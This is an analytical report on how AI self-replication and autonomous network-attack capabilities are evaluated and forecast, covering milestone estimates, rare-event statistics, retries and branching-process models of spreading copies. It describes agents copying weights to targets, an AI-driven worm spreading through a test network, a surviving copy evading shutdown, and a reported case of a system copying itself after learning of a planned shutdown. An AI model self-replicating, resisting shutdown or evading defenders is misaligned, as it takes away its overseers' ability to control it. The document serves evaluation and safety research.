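The starting state also includes the information a model is given. In one AISI test, models design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. An easy version provides the database keys for the sequences the model needs, while a hard version requires the model to work out which sequences to fetch and how. Comparing results on the two versions shows how much the supplied information helps. A replication test could do the same by giving some agents a suitable server and requiring others to find one.

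A configuration error at AISI had a similar effect on the Zero Energy results. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker who already had a foothold in the network would. Their perfect scores are therefore little evidence of whether they can break in from outside. The next version of the range will have separate tests for outside and inside starts.

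The real world can also be easier than the test. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by exploiting progress another model had left on a target. A replicating agent that finds a machine someone else has already broken into would similarly start from a better position than it would in most tests.

### The agent has to find the sequence itself

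The instructions for a subtask specify what the agent should do next. In a complete run, the agent has to decide that itself and recognise when an approach isn't working. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber skills, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, follow a branching plan or resolve errors they caused themselves. This is no longer true of the best models. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that models can now chain single tasks into full operations, and cites a group of agents that kept up an intrusion for several days.

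AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow cyber tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. But on The Last Ones, a multi-step test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 only up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5.

AISI cautions that these records can't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked a skill the next step required or couldn't sustain a long plan. Testers could find out by recreating the state in which the model stalled and starting it there. If it then succeeded, the problem was probably sustaining the plan.

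### Later stages may simply be harder

Models can do poorly at later stages because those stages are harder, even when no errors carry over from earlier ones. In its 2025 trends report, AISI shows models doing increasingly well on the first of three stages in a cyber range and poorly on the next two, and presents this as evidence that they struggle with challenges requiring success at several stages. But AISI tested each stage in isolation, so a mistake at the first could not have lowered the score at the second. The later stages must have been harder. The same applies to RepliBench, where the lowest of the four top scores was for replicating onto compute. That test also began afresh, so accumulated errors can't explain the low score.

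Average progress is also misleading because the steps differ in difficulty. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 without ever finishing. According to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*, later steps need longer series of actions and more specialist knowledge, so 22 steps, though 69% of the total, are probably well under 69% of the work. Mythos Preview's average was also not typical of its runs, since three of the ten reached step 32 and the other seven averaged only about 18.

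### Agents lose information between stages

Testers usually put everything an agent needs into the instructions for a subtask. In a complete run, the agent has to keep track of addresses, passwords and its reasons for earlier choices. One Qwen model in the Palisade experiments launched its second agent in only half of the runs where it controlled the target. The count alone doesn't show why the other runs failed at the handover. The first agent may have left out a detail the second one needed, or it may never have attempted the launch.

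A tester could measure lost information directly by running the second stage twice, once with notes the tester wrote and once with the notes the first agent left. Any consistent difference in the success rate would come from the notes.

### An early mistake goes unnoticed

An agent can pass a milestone without doing the step properly, because the milestone only records that something happened. A file can arrive incomplete, or a program can start with the wrong settings, and the problem may not show until much later.

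Opus 4.5's failures in the Palisade experiments may include errors of this kind. Most of the failures came at the last milestone, when the serving software had started but the model did not answer. We can't tell from the milestone counts whether the fault arose at that step or well before it. The running-total test by Sinha and colleagues provides clearer evidence, because a single wrong sum makes every later total wrong, but the task is far simpler. Inspecting the agent's files at every milestone of a replication test would show when such an error occurred.

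### Nobody tested a necessary component

In the plasmid tests, models could fetch DNA sequences by late 2025 even when AISI did not name them, but they still struggled to design a plasmid from end to end. For example, they joined sequences in the wrong order. Tests of retrieval don't measure assembly, which is a separate skill. The ordering mistake concerns the parts in the finished DNA, not the agent's actions, so it is weaker evidence of bad planning than it first appears.

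End-to-end runs can also leave components untested, because an agent that fails early never reaches the later steps. The Cooling Tower range focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI rightly did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version completed the range.

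Nearly all of these tests fail to measure stealth. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated controls, but nobody watches the network and responds, so Thesis9 notes that the result can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, listed the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of isolated challenges, and RAND also calls for tests with active defenders. In a replication, this gap would affect persistence most, because answering requests for an hour on an unmonitored network doesn't show that a copy could survive for a day on a monitored one.

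### Where a complete run begins and ends

Two tests can both be "end-to-end" and cover different parts of the job. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defined self-replication as making a running, separate copy with the same functions on a target device that the AI system already has access to. The test had four milestones: passing the target's authentication, transferring the code and weights, starting the model, and starting the harness so it could accept requests. The target had only basic software, so the agent had to find and install what was missing. The agent did not have to earn money, rent a server or find a vulnerable machine.

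Pan and colleagues gave each of 32 AI systems ten trials in a test built with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Eleven systems replicated. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters. A 10% rate means one success in ten trials, so the 11 systems include those that replicated only occasionally as well as those that did so often.

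| Test or definition | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Its own weights and harness, and access to a target | A separate copy with the same functions answers requests | 11 of 32 systems |
| Air and colleagues, closed models | An open model's weights and the address of a vulnerable target | The open model answers requests on the target | 0% to 81% of runs, excluding refusals |
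| Air and colleagues, continuous chain | An open model's own weights and harness, and vulnerable targets | Each copy makes the next one | One chain of three hops |
| Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 definition | Possibly weights that somebody has already leaked or stolen | The agent earns money, obtains computing power, installs itself and adapts | Tested only through 12 separate tasks |

The 81% for Opus 4.6 would be 0% under Pan and colleagues' definition, because the working copy was a Qwen model, not Opus. Pan and colleagues chose mainly open models because an agent that runs on a closed model still depends on the developer's server, and so does any copy it makes of its harness. None of their successes would meet the definition used by Air and colleagues, who required a break-in.

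### The dispute over a red line

Several international statements on AI safety list self-replication as one of a few red lines that AI should not cross. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai think their results show that existing systems can already replicate themselves. Researchers at the university had made a similar claim after an earlier experiment, in which one model copied itself in 5 of 10 trials and another in 9 of 10.

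Developers had reported very different results. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reported a score of 0% over 100 trials on autonomous replication and adaptation tasks. According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI's later tests of o1 and o3-mini and Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 1.0 found that the models could complete only a few of the key subtasks. Pan and colleagues object that the developers published too little about their harnesses for anyone to reproduce the tests.

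Much of this disagreement is about what "replication" means. Copying files to an accessible machine, installing software and starting two programs is fairly routine system administration, and the 2023 definition requires much more. Open models had crossed the red line by 2025 if it means making a working copy on a machine the system can already use. If it means surviving and spreading in the outside world without help, the Fudan experiments fall far short of showing this, and the Palisade chain shows only part of it.

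Pan and colleagues also describe runs in which a system working on something else learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without explicit instruction. The lack of instruction would matter more than the copying, because it concerns what a system chooses to do. But the researchers had constructed the scenario, and a successful example doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. In its trends report later that year, AISI said there was not yet evidence that models attempt to replicate spontaneously.

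GPT-4o scored zero in 2024, but later models have completed the Palisade task, which included a break-in. Because the tasks were different, comparing the results can't show how fast models have improved. Still, the Palisade results make it hard to cite GPT-4o's score as reassurance about current models.

### When isolated tests make the whole look too difficult

The Fudan results hint that subtask scores can also understate what a model can do. The best models in that experiment ranked well below o1 and Gemini 1.0 on many public leaderboards, yet they completed a whole replication, while o1 and Gemini 1.0 reportedly failed most of the subtasks. Differences between the tasks may account for much of this. But Pan and colleagues also used a harness that prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and to state what it had learned and what it still lacked. A weak harness can make an agent fail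 subtasks that the underlying model could pass.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen, a consulting firm, tested 18 models on breaking into a corporate network. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. When the firm gave the 15th-ranked model a harness designed for attacks, that model matched Mythos. A forecaster who had ruled it out would have been wrong, though one such result can't show how often a harness makes that much difference.

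Limited budgets have a similar effect. With a better harness, a model tested by AISI reached a 25% success rate on cyber tasks using about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. For its time-horizon measurements, AISI deliberately uses a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. This setup makes sense for comparing models over time, but the scores understate what an agent could do with more tokens. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are not conclusive, since it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

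Subtasks can also be too narrow because they test the route their designers had in mind. AISI planted no route into Zero Energy, and the two Astra models found their own by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. Constantin reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. A checklist of expected attacks would have missed it. A simpler example is the Palisade agents that downloaded weights from a public site when the testers expected them to copy the files across the network.

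Multiplying an isolated score across the steps of a long task can give a forecast that is far too low. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at AISI's expert-level narrow tasks in April. If it had the same pass rate on each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, and the steps were independent, it would complete about one run in 24,000. It completed 3 in 10, which would require a pass rate of about 96% on each independent step. Many of the steps were presumably easier than an expert-level task, and an agent in a long run can abandon an approach that isn't working and try another.

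## Estimating success rates too low to observe

An agent that fails every complete run has a measured success rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 1 in 13 chance of failing 50 runs in a row. Forecasters therefore need to know how high the true rate could be, and whether they can estimate it without running the whole task thousands of times.

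### What a string of failures rules out

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Fifty failures give an upper bound of 5.8%.

The number of runs needed to rule out a success rate is inversely proportional to that rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this number for harmful responses, and the same arithmetic applies to replication. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 consecutive failures, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. At the hardware prices and running times that Air and colleagues report, 2,995 laboratory replications would cost between about $7,500 and $24,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million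 would cost a thousand times as much, and each run would cost far more if it involved real accounts and human overseers.

Very low success rates are hard to estimate from a short series of failures. An agent that replicates in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average has a 95% chance of failing all of 50 runs, so those failures hardly distinguish it from an agent that can't replicate at all.

The bound is also weaker if runs tend to fail together. Suppose a tester uses five prompts ten times each. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a prompt. With a correlation of 0.1, the 50 runs are equivalent to about 26 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 5.8% to about 11%. The correction is approximate, and the tester cannot measure ρ from a record with no successes.

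### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). It has four steps:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, prepare a state in which the earlier ones are already complete. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions for this.
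3. Run the agent from that state several times and record how often it reaches the milestone.
4. Multiply the resulting rates.

This is the product rule, with starting states meant to match where an agent would be in a complete run. It gives late milestones as many attempts as early ones, unlike recording transition rates within complete runs.

Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent completes each in 10% of attempts, so its end-to-end success rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester who makes 100 complete runs will see no successes 90% of the time. If each milestone is a third of the work, making 100 attempts at each takes about as much work as 100 complete runs and should produce about ten successes per milestone. Multiplying the three observed rates then gives an estimate of the end-to-end rate with a standard error of about half the true rate. Matching that precision with complete runs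 would take about 3,400 runs.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) proved in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that dividing a task in this way never increases the variance of the estimate, if each milestone gets as many attempts as the whole task would. The proof assumes that the milestone success rates multiply to the end-to-end rate.

### DeepMind's self-proliferation results

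Phuong and colleagues applied the method to what they called self-proliferation, using tasks relevant to replication. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) recounts one of the results. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the success rate for a complete trial. Their Bayesian calculation initially treated every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at each milestone.

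That is a very low bound to get from 40 short attempts. Forty failures at the complete task would give an upper bound of about 9% at the same 97.5% level, more than 200 times as high. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the milestones are separate and their success rates can be multiplied. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that without any limit on how the milestones could depend on one another, testing them separately would give no advantage over testing the whole task.

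The bound also covers only one complete trial. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same record and a different statistical method to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The limit was 169 if each failure sent the agent back to the beginning and 10 if it kept its progress. Both figures assume that the agent never does better in deployment than it did from the prepared states, which the test can't check.

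These results describe models from 2023 and are now useful mainly as a record of the method. The method did not suit every task. Phuong and colleagues found it hard to define milestones for a task about a computer worm, because the right steps depended on how the language model used by the worm behaved.

### Expert best-of-N

When an agent made no progress on a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert help choose its actions. At each step, the model proposed N possible next actions, and the tester sorted them from most to least probable under the model. The expert picked the first action that seemed likely to help, and the agent carried it out. The less probable the chosen action, the more help the expert had given.

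If the expert picks the action in position i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

1 / (i × (i + 1))

Picking the first action on the list therefore multiplies the estimate by 1/2, picking the second by 1/6 and picking the third by 1/12. These fractions add up to 1 over all possible positions, so they can serve as a probability distribution over which action the expert will pick. A run in which the expert picks positions 1, 3 and 1 gets an estimate of 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or 1 in 48.

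The method can produce a number for almost any task, even one the agent would almost never complete alone. But the first factor of 1/2 is a serious flaw. If a replication takes 50 actions and the agent's first choice is right every time, the estimated success rate is about one in a quadrillion, even though the expert gave no help.

### How the two methods performed

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks where agents' success rates were high enough to measure directly. The tasks had two to eight milestones and involved writing programs, using a terminal, and solving logic and mathematics problems. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the milestone method. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 for the easier ones.

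For each task, the team made 100 complete runs and 100 attempts at each milestone. It started each attempt at a later milestone from a randomly chosen run in which the agent had reached the previous milestone, rather than from a human-written solution. It graded the complete runs twice, once by the final answer alone and once by whether the agent had also submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order.

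| Task | Final answer correct | All answers correct and in order | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 30% | 36% | 5% |
| Calculate how long a run to the Moon would take | 25% | 20% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| Write a script and feed its output into two more | 76% | 72% | 67% | 14% |
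| Work out who gave no gift | 48% | 38% | 32% | 2% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 95% | 73% | 77% | 6% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 29% | 27% | 25% | 2% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| **Mean** | **58%** | **46%** | **44%** | **3%** |

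The milestone method did well under strict grading, with the measured rate falling within the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low on every task, and the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven. Two of those misses were by less than two percentage points, which chance could explain because the measured rates also come from only 100 runs. The gaps for the folder puzzles and the freon calculation are much too large for chance to explain.

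Expert best-of-N was far worse. Its estimates averaged 3% while the agents succeeded 58% of the time, and they hardly correlated with the measured rates. The team based each estimate on only three guided runs and left out runs that failed despite the expert's help. Leaving those out should have raised the estimates, so it can't explain why they were so low.

### Where the biases come from

The milestone method counts only solutions that follow the steps the testers planned. In the folder task, 33 of the 100 complete runs reached the right final answer without getting every intermediate answer right in order. An agent can also do the steps in a different order or use an approach the testers didn't expect. In one problem, the testers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues expect this bias to grow as tasks become more complex,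 because a fixed list of milestones will cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

The bias in expert best-of-N comes from its discount. The method resembles importance sampling, which makes rare events more common and then corrects for the change. A valid correction divides the probability that the agent would take an action on its own by the probability that it takes that action when the expert chooses. This ratio should be close to 1 if nearly every proposed action would work, but expert best-of-N never uses more than 1/2. On the doubling task, picking the first action at each of eight steps would give 1 in 256, or 0.4%, which matches the estimate even though the agent succeeded 96% of the time.

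Rescaling the estimates can't fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a line of text, lowers its estimate without making it much harder. With enough of these steps, the easy task gets the same estimate as a hard one, and no formula could convert that estimate into the right success rate for both. The team also tried using the share of proposed actions that would make progress. This came closer to the measured rates, but it assumes that an agent can never recover from the actions the expert rejects.

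### Two errors in opposite directions

Højmark and colleagues found underestimates, but a milestone estimate can also be too high. Two invented replications with three milestones show how it can err in either direction.

In the first, the agent has to gain control of a machine, obtain the weights there and get the model to answer. From states the testers have prepared, it succeeds 20%, 50% and 60% of the time, which multiplies to 6%. In a complete run, however, the agent reaches the second milestone with its context window half full, and often reaches the third with the files in the wrong place. Its rates for those milestones are then only 30% and 20%, and its true end-to-end rate is

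0.20 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 1.2%

Restarting from clean states has made the estimate five times too high.

In the second, the testers require the agent to copy the weights from its starting machine. It does so 10% of the time, and its rates for the other two milestones are 20% and 60% in both kinds of test. The milestone estimate is therefore 1.2%. But a free agent could also download the weights from a public site, and by one route or the other it obtains them 70% of the time. Its true rate is

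0.20 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 8.4%

The fixed route has made the estimate seven times too low. Both errors can affect the same test, and they may partly cancel out.

The estimate for the hardest task, modifying a program, depended heavily on the starting state. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions looked poor. Starting the second milestone from those solutions produced the estimate of 0.1%. When the team started it from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The measured rate under strict grading was 1%, but one success in 100 runs is too few to tell which estimate was closer. This was also the only task with a success rate below 20%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the very low rates for which testers need these methods.

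### Newer methods for rare events

Højmark and colleagues suggested using methods for simulating rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted this technique to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. A model starts many responses, each weighted with an equal share of the total probability. At several checkpoints, the program groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It makes more copies in the promising groups and fewer in the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimated probability of the event is the combined weight of the finished responses in which it occurred.

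This avoids both errors of the milestone method, because every intermediate state comes from the model itself and any route to the event counts. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the program groups the responses, though bad grouping makes it less precise.

The method was tested on how often a small model wrote a toxic story from an innocent opening. More than a million direct samples gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per estimate, one of the better versions of the method averaged 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 repetitions. But the spread between repetitions was larger than the rate, so any one estimate could be badly wrong. This version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while a version with less informative grouping was less efficient than direct sampling.

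Other recent work also estimates rare outputs rather than rare successes by agents:

- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that multiplies conditional probabilities, as the milestone method does, but sets its levels adaptively using a score. It is concerned with probabilities as low as one in a billion.
- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites agents that act for long periods without supervision as a reason to estimate rare failures. Its method applies importance sampling to a model's possible responses to a fixed prompt.
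- *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the prompts most likely to produce a behaviour in testing to the worst ones a model will meet in use. It reports good predictions for behaviours that had not appeared in testing, but a different assumption about the extremes led to severe underestimates.

Applying weighted ensemble sampling to replication would mean copying an unfinished run, including the state of every machine and the agent's conversation history. This is feasible in a laboratory, where Air and colleagues saved snapshots of machines after successful replications and used them as starting points for later hops. But a tester can't duplicate a real cloud account or an exchange with a company's support staff in the same way.

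### No check against replication runs

None of these studies compared its estimates with observed replication rates, and nobody else appears to have published such a comparison. The Palisade records can't provide one, because they contain no restarts from individual milestones.

Testers could check the method on a model whose success rate is low but measurable, such as Opus 4.5 at 16%. They could restart the model at each milestone, both from hand-prepared states and from states it had reached itself, multiply together the success rates within each set, and compare the two products with the model's success rate in complete runs. Agreement at 16% would be encouraging, but it would not prove that the method works at 1 in 10,000, where success may depend on unusual states that the testers never sampled.

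Restarts could also tighten the upper bound on the success rate of a model that has never succeeded. GPT-5 obtained the weights in 20 of its 47 runs, then failed to start the serving software every time. Those 20 failures give an upper bound of 14% on its success rate at that step and about 6% on its overall success rate, which is no tighter than the bound from counting complete runs. If GPT-5 also failed 299 restarts from the states those 20 runs left behind, the bound for that step would fall to 1% and the overall bound to roughly 0.4%. Reaching 0.4% with complete runs alone would take about 700 runs. But the 299 restarts would share only 20 starting states, so they would provide less evidence than 299 independent attempts.

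## What retries and multiple copies change

An end-to-end success rate describes a single run. Outside a laboratory, an agent that fails can often try again, and every working copy it makes can also try to replicate. Copies can therefore spread even when most attempts fail, provided each copy gets enough attempts before somebody stops it.

### From one attempt to ten

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the only alternative to at least one success is k failures in a row. Solving for p turns a published pass@k back into a rate per attempt:

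p = 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k)

A pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate per attempt of 1 − 0.5^0.1, or about 6.7%. A pass@10 of 90% corresponds to 21% per attempt, and one of 99% to 37%. An agent that succeeds 6.7% of the time needs 15 attempts on average for its first success, and 44 for a 95% chance of at least one.

Air and colleagues cite 15 RepliBench task families in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% pass@10. Each of these scores implies an average single-attempt pass rate above 6.7% in that family. This minimum holds even if some tasks in a family are harder than others, because variation in difficulty makes retries less useful.

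Testers also have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate needs at least k of them. Putting the observed pass rate into the formula above gives a biased estimate, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations. They used a standard estimator that calculates how often k attempts, picked at random from the n on record, would include a success:

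estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here c is the number of successes and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A single success in 20 attempts gives an estimated pass@10 of 50%, while the simple formula gives 40%.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against treating a standard error of zero as certainty. The estimator produces that value when an agent passes every attempt or fails every attempt.

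### What the agent can repeat

The value of a retry depends on how much work the agent has to redo. In an invented example, replication takes five independent steps, and the agent passes each one 6.7% of the time. If any failure sends it back to the beginning, ten attempts at the whole sequence give it about a 1 in 74,000 chance of success. If it keeps its progress and gets ten attempts at each step, it has a 50% chance of passing each step and a 3% chance of passing all five.

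Real replications probably fall between these cases, because an agent can repeat some failed steps but not others.

### A worm that kept trying

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe one they built in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single GPU. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm into an isolated network of 33 machines for seven days. The copies worked in parallel, and when one failed on a machine, another could try that machine later.

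The flow chart in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* counts 954 attempts, each consisting of one copy's work on one machine.

| Stage | Attempts | Transition rate | Cumulative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a machine | 954 | | 100% |
| Identify its weakness | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Gain administrator access | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Start a working copy | 306 | 88% | 32% |

Going by the counts, the 44% success rate covers only attempts that had identified the weakness, although the paper's text describes it as a rate over all attempts. The rate over all attempts was 36%. The worm took control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines on average, or 70%. The paper reports this as 73.8% of the network, but that is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified. *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, an analysis from the market research firm Forrester, repeats the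 73.8% as the worm's overall success rate.

Even the corrected 36% is a poor estimate of how often the worm would succeed against a machine it had not tried before. Copies moved on from machines they had taken but kept returning to those they had failed to take, so most of the failures came from the hard machines. Averaging Guan and colleagues' per-machine rates, which weights every machine equally, raises the figure to about 48%.

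Retries clearly helped the worm spread. It made about 64 attempts per run, fewer than two per machine. With 32% of attempts succeeding, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network.

### Why over a third of the machines had no copy

The worm made some progress on most of the machines it failed to copy itself to. In an average run, 12.6 machines had no copy. The worm failed to identify the weakness on 1.7 of these, identified it but did not gain control on 8.2, and gained control but did not start a copy on 2.7.

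The machines varied widely in difficulty. If they had all been equally hard, finishing the job would have taken about 39 more attempts, or a little over four days at the worm's average pace. But the worm gained control of the easiest machine in 15 of 15 attempts and the hardest in 1 of 54. The six hardest machines took up nearly a third of all attempts and account for almost half of the cases in which the worm failed to gain control of a vulnerable machine within the week.

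At a rate of 1 success in 54 attempts, the worm would need about 37 attempts for an even chance of taking over the hardest machine. It made between three and four attempts a week, so this would take around ten weeks, although the pace would probably increase once fewer machines were left. One success is too few to estimate the success rate well.

Time mattered more for the middle group of machines. The worm took one machine in that group in 9 of the 15 runs, succeeding in 9 of 44 attempts. If attempts were independent, ten per run would give it a 90% chance of taking that machine. The worm was also still spreading when the runs ended. It needed about five days to reach half the network, and it added roughly four more machines in the last two days. In a longer experiment, it would probably have taken much of the middle group and left a few machines untaken for weeks.

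The attempts were not fully independent either. Copies shared what they had learned, which could make later attempts easier. Some attempts left a service on the target unresponsive, which made later ones harder. In ten of the runs, a configuration error made one machine impossible to take over.

### What made the spread easier

Guan and colleagues designed the network to test whether the worm could adapt to different machines, and made several other parts of its job easy. They intended every machine to have at least one exploitable weakness, and every machine could reach every other. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or monitoring. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the worm could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones, or survive once defenders respond.

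The 88% replication rate also depends on tools the researchers wrote for packaging, installing and launching the worm. Without them, the agent kept making syntax errors. When the tools failed, the agent still had to resolve problems with permissions and missing software, so the rate measures the model and the tools together.

The copies in the main runs were also incomplete. They contained the harness but did not run their own model. They sent requests back through the worm to a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network. The pool could handle about ten requests at a time for each run, roughly the capacity a worm would have after capturing a few GPU machines. None of these copies would meet the criterion used by Air and colleagues, which required a model running on the target.

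A separate test covered the missing step. The agent began with administrator access to one of five GPU machines and had to install the model, get it serving requests and launch a copy that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), compared with 30 of 32 for an ordinary copy without a local model. In the main runs, the agent gained control in about 52% of attempts on those five machines. Multiplying that by the 68.8% deployment rate suggests that about 36% of attempts on a GPU machine would produce an independent copy, if the deployment rate carried over to machines the worm had broken into itself.

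### When copies make copies

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before it is stopped. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections. If each copy gets k attempts and succeeds at each with probability p, then

R = kp

The simplest model of what happens next is a branching process. Each copy makes a random number of new copies, independently of the others and with the same probabilities, and then stops. If each copy makes R new copies on average, a single starting copy leads to an average of Rⁿ copies in generation n. If R is 1 or less, the line is certain to die out eventually, unless every copy makes exactly one more. If R is above 1, the line may grow without limit, but it can still die out early by chance.

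Let q be the chance that a line started by one copy dies out. For that to happen, each of the copy's k attempts must either fail, with probability 1 − p, or produce a new copy whose own line dies out, with probability pq. Therefore

q = (1 − p + pq)^k

and q is the smallest solution between 0 and 1.

Air and colleagues measured success rates of 6% to 19% for one Qwen model, depending on the target. Suppose every copy gets ten attempts before shutdown. At 6%, R is 0.6 and extinction is certain, after an average of 1.5 new copies in total. At 19%, R is 1.9 and the extinction probability q is about 19%, which leaves roughly an 81% chance of lasting growth. Most of that extinction risk comes from the 12% chance that the first copy fails all ten attempts.

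The threshold is a success rate of 1/k, or 10% here. An agent with a 6% success rate would cross it if each copy made 17 attempts, so a forecast of growth depends as much on how long copies last as on how often their attempts succeed. The measured rates don't establish which side of the threshold this model is on, because multiplying their 95% confidence intervals by ten gives an R of 0.3 to 1.3 for the harder target and 1.0 to 3.3 for the easier one.

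Starting with several copies protects a line against early bad luck. With R at 1.9, three independent copies have less than a 1% chance of all dying out, although shared faults would raise that chance. Extra copies only delay extinction if R is 0.6.

In a run that Guan and colleagues excluded from their results, one surviving copy was enough to spread the worm across the network again. The worm had found a file of administrator passwords that they had packaged with it by mistake. When they tried to stop every copy after 80 hours, they missed one, which still had the passwords.

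A high success rate for the first agent does not guarantee a high R. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs in the Palisade experiments, but it was installing a Qwen agent rather than a copy of itself. Given ten attempts, it would create about eight Qwen agents. If each then had an R of 0.6, replication would stop after about 20 copies in total, on average.

Growth could be fast while it lasted. Air and colleagues report that their continuous chain of three hops, which had no failed attempts to slow it, took 2 hours and 41 minutes. At up to an hour per attempt, a copy would need up to ten hours to make ten attempts in a row. At that pace and with an R of 1.9, the tenth generation would have about 600 copies after roughly four days.

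The branching process assumes that targets never run out. If half of the machines that copies attack are secure or already taken, and copies can't tell which, they waste half of their attempts and an R of 1.9 falls to 0.95. The worm at first spread roughly linearly in the 33-machine network, whereas a branching process with R above 1 would grow exponentially. The small network and the shared GPUs may both have slowed the worm.

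That experiment can't give a value of R either. Dividing the number of new copies by the total, including the original, gives a result below 1 for any finite outbreak that starts with one copy, however fast it was growing when the testers stopped it. Here, dividing 20.4 by 21.4 gives 0.95.

### Failed attempts can expose the agent

Retrying carries a risk if an attempt can alert a defender. Forrester makes this objection to the worm experiment, arguing that modern security controls could have detected the failed attempts. There were 648 failed attempts across the 15 runs, or about two for every new copy.

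A simple way to include this cost is to give each attempt, successful or not, a probability d of getting the copy stopped immediately afterwards. Copies it has already made carry on. With a maximum of k attempts,

R = p × (1 − (1 − d)^k) / d

The fraction is the average number of attempts a copy gets. The table applies the formula to the earlier illustration, with k = 10 and invented values of d.

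| Chance of being stopped after each attempt | Average attempts per copy | R at 6% success | R at 19% success | Chance of lasting growth at 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.60 | 1.90 | 81% |
| 5% | 8.0 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 58% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 0.39 | 1.24 | 32% |
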